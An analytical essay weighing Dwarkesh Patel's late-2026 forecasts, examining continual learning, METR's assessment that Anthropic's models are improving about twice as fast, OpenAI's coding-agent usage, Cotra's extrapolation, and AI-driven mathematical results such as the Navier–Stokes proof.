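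Patel doesn't explain why an inventor of learning algorithms must be a good learner. The best argument for it is probably that research is itself learning on the job. A scientist spends months on a problem, remembers which ideas failed and gradually learns what is worth trying. A model that started afresh each session would keep repeating its mistakes. But inventors don't generally need the ability they are trying to create. Aircraft designers, for example, don't need to be able to fly. Written records and automatic experiments might also make up for a poor memory better in AI research than in video editing. Patel's argument therefore depends on how much AI research requires learning on the job, and in December he treated the research as completely dependent on it.

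He also argued that the companies didn't seem to believe in the plan. Automating Sutskever doesn't require teaching a model to make a consultant's PowerPoint slides. Companies were teaching such skills anyway, so Patel inferred that they expected their models to keep generalising badly. As with Excel, the need for revenue also explains this behaviour.

Daniel Kokotajlo had described a more gradual path six months earlier, in his comment on the June essay. He expected the speed-up to begin once AI was superhuman at coding and to grow as AI took over the rest of the research. Flexible learning on the job would arrive somewhere along the way. In the *AI 2027* scenario, developers first add a round of training every week, then every day, using more and more data from real work. This "janky unprincipled" method appears in early 2027, and better ones replace it by mid-year.

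On this account, the automated researchers start with a crude version of continual learning that humans helped to make, then improve it. That answers Patel's joke better than he allowed, because each new version would lose less on every sale. This is only a scenario, and Kokotajlo acknowledged in a follow-up comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that AI agents had turned out slightly worse than he had expected a year before. Another reader asked whether code and artificial data could replace scarce real-world experience, citing driving through construction zones, which are full of small details that no one would think to put in a training set.

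How long such inventions take is also uncertain. Patel pointed out in June that training a model on checkable mathematics and code looks simple in hindsight, yet two years passed between GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Mowshowitz guessed that going from a clear, working idea to a finished system took only about four months, and that most of the delay came before that. If he was right, automated researchers would save the most time by finding and testing ideas faster. By November 2026 Patel had come to believe in the automated researcher, largely because he now thought computers could check much of its work.

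### Many agents, one pool

In December 2025 Patel still expected AI to become superhuman. He thought that once AGI existed, it would improve mainly through experience, as people do, whereas other people's scenarios mostly had AI systems writing the code for better AI systems.

Millidge had suggested to him how this might work. Agents would do jobs, then bring what they had learned back to a central "hive mind" model. Developers would periodically train the central model on all of it together and send out improved agents. Each agent could be quite specialised, with a small core of general reasoning ability plus the knowledge for its job.

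He didn't expect the first company with continual learning to dominate the market. Continual learning would probably improve gradually, as in-context learning had since GPT-3. Customers would see a weak early version, and rivals would work out how it was done and soon match it. Companies had previously hoped that user data or synthetic training data would give them a self-reinforcing lead, but competition had become fiercer.

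Pooled experience should also have diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal, the next thousand less, and the millionth might see nothing important that the others had missed. Patel guessed that the benefit would follow a power law in the number of agents. If errors were proportional to the number of agents raised to the power −0.3, an exponent chosen for illustration, going from one agent to a thousand would cut errors about eightfold, and another eightfold cut would take a million agents.

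A reader of the December essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site agreed about consulting but not about AI research, arguing that even the billionth copy might find something new and important there. Separately, Greenblatt had argued in June that if learning efficiently from each experience takes a lot of computation, pooling may not produce superintelligence quickly even after someone has invented the method.

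Agents can't pool experience from the whole economy until they are working throughout it, so the public would see superintelligence coming if it arrived by this route. There may be much less warning with Patel's newer route, automated research inside an AI company.

### Continual learning in 2026

Experts disagreed at the start of the year about how hard the problem was. Sutskever had sided with Patel. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said in August 2025 that there was some evidence it was "not as difficult as it seems", and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Andrej Karpathy thought the field was three to five big papers away. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI doubted that it needed a special solution, because companies could get something indistinguishable from human learning by continuing to scale existing systems.

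The methods in commercial use were workarounds. Besides long contexts and databases of notes, developers used low-rank adaptation, which adds a small set of trainable weights to a model and leaves the original weights unchanged. Each added set takes no more memory than a short phone video, which is enough for small adjustments but not for teaching a model a very different skill.

Google Research had proposed more ambitious changes to the architecture. Its Titans design adds a small memory module that changes its own weights during use when the input is surprising. Nested Learning, published in November 2025, combines fast layers that update immediately with slow layers that change little, which protects older knowledge. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks. But it had at most 1.3 billion weights, compared with an estimated trillion in Google's Gemini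 3 Pro, and the benchmarks measured how well it retained information, not whether it could learn new skills in real work.

Nested Learning's lead author, Ali Behrouz, doubted it would be enough. Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote the textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that it probably just made the model "forget a little bit less". Liu's standard for human-level learning is close to Patel's. The system would have to gather training data from its own experience, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and learn the lesson without forgetting older ones. Nobody had demonstrated this by January.

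Patel still thinks AI models lack the ability to learn on the job. In his reply of 24 November 2026, he calls it "totally wrong" to look at GPT-6 and conclude that it could automate all white-collar work, since the abilities models lack still make them less productive. He names the speed at which people master an unfamiliar video game as one of the main differences between them and current AIs. By his account, Douglas's prediction had not come true with five weeks of the year left. Patel is judging as a heavy user of released models, and AI companies may have better methods that they haven't made public.

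## Evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI that AI speeds up AI research

Patel cites three sources as evidence that AI already speeds up AI research: METR's report on how fast Anthropic's models are improving, an OpenAI post on how heavily its researchers use AI agents, and an Anthropic post estimating how much of its research AI now leads. The case for a speed-up depends mainly on METR's report, because METR tried to measure results, while the two posts mostly describe how researchers work.

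### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published the findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time investigators at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

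*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling its access to Anthropic unprecedented. Anthropic showed METR its measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts of a future model's performance. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR relied heavily on numbers Anthropic had produced about itself.

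The investigators don't seem to have been looking for a dramatic result. Mowshowitz was surprised to learn that METR's team had not expected a substantial speedup. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

### Twice the earlier pace

METR's main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI uses to combine models' results on many benchmarks into a single score. The slope of the scores plotted against time shows how fast the models are improving.

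METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8). At the central estimate, Anthropic makes nearly as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier rate.

That interval covers only the uncertainty within one way of doing the analysis. When METR made other reasonable choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Based on this analysis and its other evidence, METR judges that Anthropic is likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. According to Bot Mutiny, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

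The result depends partly on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz says that the released models alone could suggest a single jump with Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model from the spring of 2026, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. He thinks the internal models rule out that interpretation. Including the recent internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9, from about 1.7 in the documentation for one of Anthropic's smaller models.

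METR got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. It suggested that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Alternatively, it said, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case the Anthropic-only figure is the better guide. Other companies might also have sped up less than Anthropic, which matters because Patel uses the report as evidence about "the frontier" and not just about one company.

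Reasoning models also complicate the comparison. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of these models, which brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, about six months before the first reasoning model came out. Those slower months lower the baseline, so some of the later speed-up may come from a new training method that human researchers invented.

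METR seems to accept part of this, since it thinks causes other than AI assistance probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain that acceleration. It guesses that AI caused most of the October 2026 acceleration, perhaps about 80%, though it says this estimate is substantially uncertain.

The 80% is AI's share of the extra speed. If Anthropic is moving twice as fast as before, AI would account for 0.8 of the additional 1.0, which alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. If Anthropic is moving 1.4 times as fast, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.3 times the old one, the top of the range Greenblatt had expected.

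### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR reports that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. This is plausible, since details of how a company trains its models are valuable to competitors. But outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%, because Anthropic redacted that too.

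The hidden evidence may not all be stronger than the public evidence. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were quite unsure how to put it together. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complains that the public received a verdict without the evidence for it. The complaint is fair, although METR did describe the important gaps and publish the index result, which gives readers something specific to dispute.

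Brinsa also says that Anthropic's public and private accounts differed before METR's report. In its public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using the private figures, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

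Anthropic had reached nearly the same number some months before METR did. Both organisations used Anthropic's data, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they had used separate data.

The number matters because Anthropic has a safety threshold near it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic might therefore prefer a lower estimate. It might also gain from a higher one, since faster improvement could attract investors. Anthropic had recently listed on the stock market, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

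### How Patel summarises the report

Patel devotes one sentence to METR's report, writing that METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress on "well-scoped tasks" is twice what it was a year ago, with AI likely responsible for most of the acceleration. He keeps two important qualifications, the restriction to well-scoped tasks and the word "likely". The Associated Press report carried by Scripps News as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) dropped the first, and opened by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

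Patel makes the finding sound more certain than it is. He leaves out the range from 1.1 to 2.9, the figure of 1.4 for all developers and the redactions. Leaving out the uncertainty matters because he introduces the report as evidence that AI is "dramatically" speeding up progress. A doubling would justify that word, but a factor of 1.3 probably would not, and METR would not find 1.3 surprising. There are also trivial differences in dates. His "a year ago" stands for the average pace over the nineteen months ending in October 2025, and his three months were eleven weeks.

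### What OpenAI's researchers spend on agents

Patel takes his next figure from OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026). Over the summer, the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by usage increased their use of internal coding agents from about $1,000 to more than $7,000 a day. Coding agents are AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision. At $7,000 a day, a working year of 250 days comes to $1.75 million.

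Emberson notes in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that the figures use API prices, the rates that outside customers pay to use a model. No customer pays this money. A sevenfold rise in three months is consistent with the doubling time in Emberson's title. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the highest use had reached $23,000 a day by November. If that figure covers a comparable group of people, the doubling time had lengthened to about six weeks.

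Spending is an input to research. A researcher can start ten agents on variations of the same idea and discard nine of the results, which raises the bill tenfold even if the research goes no faster. The heaviest users are by definition unrepresentative, and people will use a tool for work of very little value when their employer pays. Some of the growth in spending could come from agents taking on harder jobs, and some from agents using more words to do the same job.

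The figure is still some evidence that the agents are useful. Chips that run agents for OpenAI's staff can't train a new model or serve paying customers at the same time, so OpenAI must think the agents are useful, or it would limit them. The company's belief is informed, because it has seen the agents' work, but the figure doesn't show how many more discoveries result from spending an extra $6,000 a day.

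OpenAI had also calculated that agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, warned against treating this as threefold productivity, because it measures running time rather than discoveries or better models. OpenAI itself cautioned that the overall pace of progress would probably not keep up with these measures, because AI research has many potential bottlenecks. People still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

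In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" by September. It defined this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, within the period Patel considers likely.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*, followed on 18 November. It covers inputs, such as agent use, separately from outputs, such as experiments and OpenAI's own capabilities index. Udinmwen reports that agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help, and that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks in inference (running a trained model).

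The intern sounds less reliable in these results than in the September announcement. Both descriptions can be true, because a system can sometimes finish a task that takes several days and still fail more than half of the tasks that take an afternoon. But a researcher has to find and fix the failures, and the bill for agents doesn't include that time.

### What it means for Claude to "lead"

Anthropic's figure is closer to a measure of work done. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September post from Anthropic, proposes that AI companies publish how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the companies divide their compute. Patel cites Anthropic's figure for the first of these, which is that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in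 February.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, explains how Anthropic arrived at this figure. The company used a scale from Epoch AI that resembles the levels for self-driving cars. It runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where the AI works entirely on its own. "Leads" corresponds to AL4, where the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

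Anthropic then collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents for July. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 kinds of task, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind and how much AI was involved, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. More than 90% of the work was at the collaboration level or above, and none reached AL5.

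This method is more careful than counting lines of code, and the sample is large. The obvious weakness is that Claude was judging itself. A model might give AI too much credit or miss work that leaves few written traces, such as a conversation where two researchers decide to drop a project. Anthropic also chose the categories. An outside team could check the results fairly easily by having human judges repeat the exercise on a few hundred of the tasks.

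Even if the 26% figure is accurate, the resulting speedup is uncertain. If Claude did that share of the work instantly and had no effect on the rest, the company would work 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast, because people would still have to do the other 74%. The real gain could be larger, since Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, since supervision takes time and the easiest quarter of the tasks may not have been what limited the company's speed.

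The rise since February is more striking than the level. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's data and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research might be almost fully automated by the end of that year. His method assumes that the remaining tasks will be automated as quickly as the first ones. This is doubtful because companies usually automate the easier tasks first, although AI progress in mathematics over the past year has counted against the same objection there.

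Anthropic had earlier reported in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in the organisation's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times the code implies that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive.

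### Tasks that need judgment

METR's index result concerns well-specified tasks, but research also includes much work that is not well specified, such as deciding which question is worth asking and whether a surprising result is real. METR tested some of this work in its capability update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Unlike the study inside Anthropic, the update covers models that anyone can use.

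METR's time horizon measures the length of task a model can complete, based on how long the task takes people. This length had been doubling about every four months, and METR had been running out of hard tasks. Anthropic mentions that Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos, could work for at least sixteen hours, near the limit of what METR could then measure. The November update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

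Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America, but the models did worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, a job its own staff do, and the staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

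Designing tests is part of AI research, so complete failure at it is a problem for anyone who expects an automated AI researcher within months. The result covers only public models, and a company's internal models may do better. Anthropic has some evidence that judgment improves with each model. It picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone off in an unhelpful direction, and asked various models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session had turned out, compared the suggestions with what the human did. It preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview 64% of the time. Because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the human had chosen badly, these numbers don't mean that the model has better judgment than its researchers. They do suggest that models are improving at small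 decisions within a project, whereas METR tested whether models could come up with a good idea for a whole project.

### Cotra's extrapolation

The day after METR's report, Ajeya Cotra (2026) drew a much stronger conclusion from it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She wrote in the subtitle that if acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". She called the report the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version.

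Cotra first works out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Capabilities depend on training compute and on better algorithms, which Anthropic has sometimes called "compute multipliers" because each one has the same effect as extra chips. If compute grows at its usual rate and the overall rate of progress doubles, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast as before. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which follows if algorithms previously supplied between two-thirds and half of all progress. She widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and its causes.

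Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so extra labour is only part of what produces better algorithms. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, in what economists call a Cobb-Douglas model:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute keeps growing as before, labour must increase by the square of the desired speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. She raises this to about tenfold because researchers would use up the easy ideas sooner, making new ones harder to find. She calls the tenfold figure very uncertain, and compares such an increase to a bubble in which Anthropic's researchers experience ten days for every day outside.

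The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal importance. If labour's exponent were one-third instead of one-half, the same calculation would give 8 to 27 times before any allowance for harder ideas. An exponent of two-thirds would give about 3 to 5 times.

Cotra finds support in informal reports from Anthropic's staff of a roughly twelvefold benefit from their internal models. There are good reasons to discount these reports. In May, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to an earlier claim, called it very unlikely that AI was then as useful as making every employee four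 times faster at everything. If that was right, an increase to ten times by the autumn would have been extraordinarily quick.

The extrapolation adds a feedback loop in which better models speed up the researchers, who then produce better models sooner. The outcome depends on how much progress it takes to double the pace again, and on whether that amount stays the same from one doubling to the next.

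A simple example, with numbers that are not Cotra's, shows how much this matters. Suppose Anthropic now makes two years of progress per year, measured at the old pace, and each further year's worth of progress doubles its speed. The first doubling would take six months, the second three months, and the third six weeks, with all later doublings happening within twelve months of the start. In theory the speed would become infinite, but some other limit, such as the supply of chips, would slow progress before then. The models could still have improved enormously by that point.

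If each doubling instead requires twice as much progress as the one before, every doubling takes six months. The first year then brings three years of progress at the old pace, which is fast but not explosive. If each requires three times as much as the last, the doublings take six months, then nine, then more than thirteen, and the acceleration gradually fades. Superintelligence within a year probably requires something close to the first case, unless it is only a few years of ordinary progress away. Cotra presents the extrapolation as conditional and calls it naive, so she isn't claiming to have shown which case is correct.

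### A faster pace and a rising one

Patel's evidence is good enough to support the first step of his argument. By the autumn of 2026, AI agents were doing a large and growing part of the daily work at Anthropic and OpenAI, and Anthropic's models were very probably improving faster than before, partly as a result. The size of the speed-up is much less certain than its existence. A doubling is a reasonable best guess for Anthropic on well-specified tasks, and the same evidence would also fit a smaller speed-up across the industry.

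METR's central number compares the average speed of research before October 2025 with the average after. The result would be the same whether the pace jumped to 1.9 times its earlier level in late 2025 and stayed there, or rose steadily and was still rising. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures show use of AI rising throughout 2026, which makes a continuing rise in pace more plausible, although use can grow sevenfold without research speeding up nearly as much.

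Cotra's reasoning also explains how the acceleration could end. When research goes faster, researchers exhaust the easy discoveries sooner, and each new improvement takes more work. Anthropic can't hire people fast enough to compensate. AI's help therefore has to keep growing just to hold progress at twice the old pace, and grow faster still to raise the pace further. If models stopped becoming more useful to researchers for a year, progress would slow.

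The remaining human work limits the speed too. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research could go at most ten times as fast. Anthropic expects human review to become a bottleneck if people can't check code as quickly as Claude writes it. It also describes a future in which the trend stalls, perhaps because more compute and data don't produce a great researcher's judgment, but it considers this unlikely.

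METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica. This is the best evidence that the pace will keep rising, and METR saw the private data. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz points out, so outsiders can't tell how hard METR looked or what it considered.

Repeating the AECI measurement in autumn 2027 would show more clearly than any argument from the present figures whether the speedup is compounding. If Anthropic's pace were then four times the old rate, that would be strong evidence that it is. If the pace were still about twice the old rate, AI would be making a large and lasting contribution to research, but Anthropic would be far from making six years of progress in one, as Patel expects with an automated AI researcher.

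## Why he treats mathematics as a preview

METR's best guess for Anthropic is a doubling of the pace of research, which would not by itself bring superintelligence by 2030. Patel expects AI research to speed up much more than that because he has watched AI do something similar in mathematics, which he calls a preview of what will happen to AI research. The recent history of mathematics did a lot to change his mind.

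### From arithmetic to open problems

Patel describes AI's progress in mathematics in five stages. In 2023 a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 it could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition. In 2025 AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the top contest for school students. Early in 2026 it was solving open problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left hundreds of them. Then it solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each.

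The first and third stages are about right. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls people mocking models a few years ago for failing to multiply consistently, and dates OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's Olympiad golds to mid-2025.

Patel's description of AI in 2024 is too harsh. Grant Sanderson, who makes the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, says in an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI only just missed Olympiad gold that year. It solved the geometry problem by brute force in nineteen seconds, but two of the six problems were in combinatorics, where it struggled. A second geometry problem in place of one of those would have been enough for gold. Patel's description therefore fits the chatbots of 2024 better than it fits the best systems built for the contest.

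He says that at the Erdős stage people could still explain the results away, since perhaps nobody had tried those problems or a similar solution was already in print. They had good reason to be suspicious. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, an OpenAI vice-president announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had only found existing solutions. That explanation soon stopped being plausible, when GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. Jared Lichtman, a leading expert on these sets, judged the proof worthy of "The Book", Erdős's imaginary collection of perfect proofs.

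Progress over the following months was quick but less sudden than Patel's list suggests. In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, about how many pairs among *n* points can be exactly one unit apart. In June the best model answered six or seven of ten research-level questions in a test called First Proof (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*). In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which included a result in Ramsey theory that the mathematician Timothy Gowers hadn't necessarily expected to see in his lifetime.

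### The 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The prize question was whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without bound in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) answers that it can. The proof describes a vortex that spirals inward and stretches under a smooth outside force while its energy stays finite. OpenAI announced the result on 8 September, more than two months before Patel's essay, although he writes that it was "about a month ago".

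About 10,000 AI agents, sharing ideas by message, found the proof 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first of them. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

OpenAI's staff steered the search. They had heard a rumour that someone else had solved two Millennium problems, so they set agents to work on all the open ones. Some groups tried to prove each version of the Navier–Stokes statement, and others tried to disprove it. When about 100 agents solved a related problem for fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. They also passed each group's best ideas to the others.

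The agents also built on earlier work by two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whom Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credits with much of the approach. They had combined infinitely many well-behaved solutions into one with a singularity, but the combined force was no longer smooth. The prize rules required a smooth force, so the remaining step was to make it smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two men the heroes of the story.

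So AI took 88 hours to finish a problem after people had found a promising approach. This weakens the comparison with decades of human failure, but it does little to weaken Patel's argument about AI research, because an automated AI researcher would also start with everything human researchers had worked out, including whatever its own company had kept secret.

### October and November

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. It had given its model about 4,000 problems, so roughly one in eleven produced a result. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. OpenAI provided a complete Lean proof for 42%. By 10 October it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, which is normal for new mathematics.

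The most striking paper concerned the Riemann zeta function, whose nontrivial zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that these zeros all have real part 1/2. Nobody had previously proved that any strip of fixed width between real parts 0 and 1 was free of zeros. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, so the number of primes below *x* differs from the predicted number by at most roughly *x* to the power 7/8.

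In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) argued on 12 August that models could not yet be better than all humans at every part of mathematics, because their speed would then have produced a flood of results. That flood came eight weeks later, which removed his evidence that models hadn't overtaken people at everything. It doesn't prove that they had, since a model could be much faster at solving stated problems and still be worse at other parts of the subject.

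Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the full Riemann hypothesis with Claude on 20 November, a week after Patel's essay, and published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians used several proof-checking programs to confirm the next day that every step was valid. Patel had chosen mathematics as his example before he could have known about this, which counts somewhat in favour of his judgement about where the field was going.

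### Persistence and connection

Patel thinks AI succeeds in mathematics through "incredible persistence" and a superhuman ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. Both are much more useful when a computer can check the work. If a model were wrong ten times out of eleven, people would find it exhausting to check its work themselves, but a proof checker can discard the failures for them.

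The agents used about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes. In his interview with Noam Brown, Patel compared this to one person thinking full-time for 4,000 years. Divided among 10,000 agents, that is about five months of thought each, completed in under four days.

Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that most of the October results each took between 1 and 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000. Navier–Stokes therefore took at least 6,500 times as many tokens as a typical result. If failed attempts cost the same as successful ones, OpenAI spent about $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem on which it made progress. Persistence in October mostly meant making a modest effort on each of thousands of problems.

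There is also good evidence of AI connecting distant fields. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says he found a favourite trick of his in OpenAI's solutions to two problems "so different, they could not be farther apart". The trick replaces one kind of geometric object with another from ergodic theory. Alpöge has described guiding the search for the Riemann proof from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. Claude then made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

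This matters to Patel because two or three years earlier he had asked Dario Amodei why language models, which know so much about so many fields, had not connected those ideas and made new discoveries. He thought a moderately intelligent person who remembered that much would have noticed something. In November 2026 he writes "lo and behold, here we are", and points to the hundreds of results in mathematics.

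Patel's answer covers only part of his question. When he retold the question to Sanderson, he used a medical example, in which someone who knew the whole literature might notice that one drug could treat two apparently unrelated conditions. But his evidence that models now make such connections comes from mathematics, which he describes as wholly verifiable. A proof checker can't test a medical hypothesis, so discoveries in medicine could still be missing for the reason he originally suspected.

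Sanderson had thought that if AI proved the Riemann hypothesis by linking two existing fields, the skills involved would be quite different from those that office work needs. If it had to build a large new theory first, he would be surprised if that level of intelligence didn't carry over to the rest of the economy. Alpöge's account sounds closer to the first case, though it's hard to be sure because nobody has read the whole proof. Patel can accept Sanderson's distinction because his forecast at first needs the skill to carry over only to AI research.

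### Are most of the results counterexamples?

Patel concedes that AI has made most of its progress in parts of mathematics that are easy to verify, "like finding counterexamples (rather than coming up with new theories, say)". A counterexample is a single case that refutes a general claim. His best-known examples are counterexamples. The unit-distance result is an arrangement of points that Erdős thought impossible, and the Navier–Stokes result is a flow that breaks down.

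He conceded too much, since Leech and colleagues classify only 78 of the 372 October results (21%) as counterexamples. Gowers had already pointed out in August that models could prove difficult statements as well as refute them.

The broadest test is djbinder's 2 December count, which ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. The earlier record for a whole year was four, so the recent rate is about sixteen times that record. AI seems to rely on counterexamples slightly less than people do. Among the top 300 problems, they made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

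This ranking also addresses the concern that a long list of solved problems could consist mostly of easy ones, since AI companies decide which problems to try and which successes to announce. Mathematicians had been writing about the problems at the top of djbinder's list for years before AI could attempt them.

The count supports Patel's argument, because the ability to prove general statements is a better sign of broad research skill than a talent for finding odd cases. But the count includes only solutions to listed problems, so it would omit a new theory or field of mathematics, however important.

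### When verification takes a century

Patel had been asking about new theories earlier in 2026, when he doubted that fast checking would be enough for science. In the introduction to *Terence Tao*, his interview with the mathematician, he noted the common view that AI will make especially fast progress in science because it can check its ideas quickly. He objected that confirming a correct idea can take decades or even millennia. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre of the solar system, but his predictions were less accurate than those of Ptolemy's older system, which had the Earth there. Astronomers who looked only at accuracy would have kept Ptolemy's system. Patel thought theories like Copernicus's survive through judgment that people can't put into words, let alone build into reinforcement learning.

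Tao largely agreed. He said AI had made generating ideas almost effortless, so verification was now the bottleneck. Whether an idea is fruitful depends partly on what later scientists do with it, so it may never be possible to train a model to recognise fruitful ideas as directly as it learns to solve a local problem. He also warned about patterns that fit by luck. The astronomer Johann Bode found a rule for the distances of the planets that correctly predicted Uranus but was far off for Neptune.

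In the Sanderson interview, recorded after the unit-distance result and before Navier–Stokes, Patel applied the same idea to mathematics. Niels Abel proved in the nineteenth century that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois reached the same result a few years later through the symmetries of the solutions, and his approach led to group theory, which is now important in physics and cryptography. A checker would have accepted either proof, but Patel said it might have taken a hundred years to find out that Galois's was more valuable. Even human experts at the time rejected Galois's papers.

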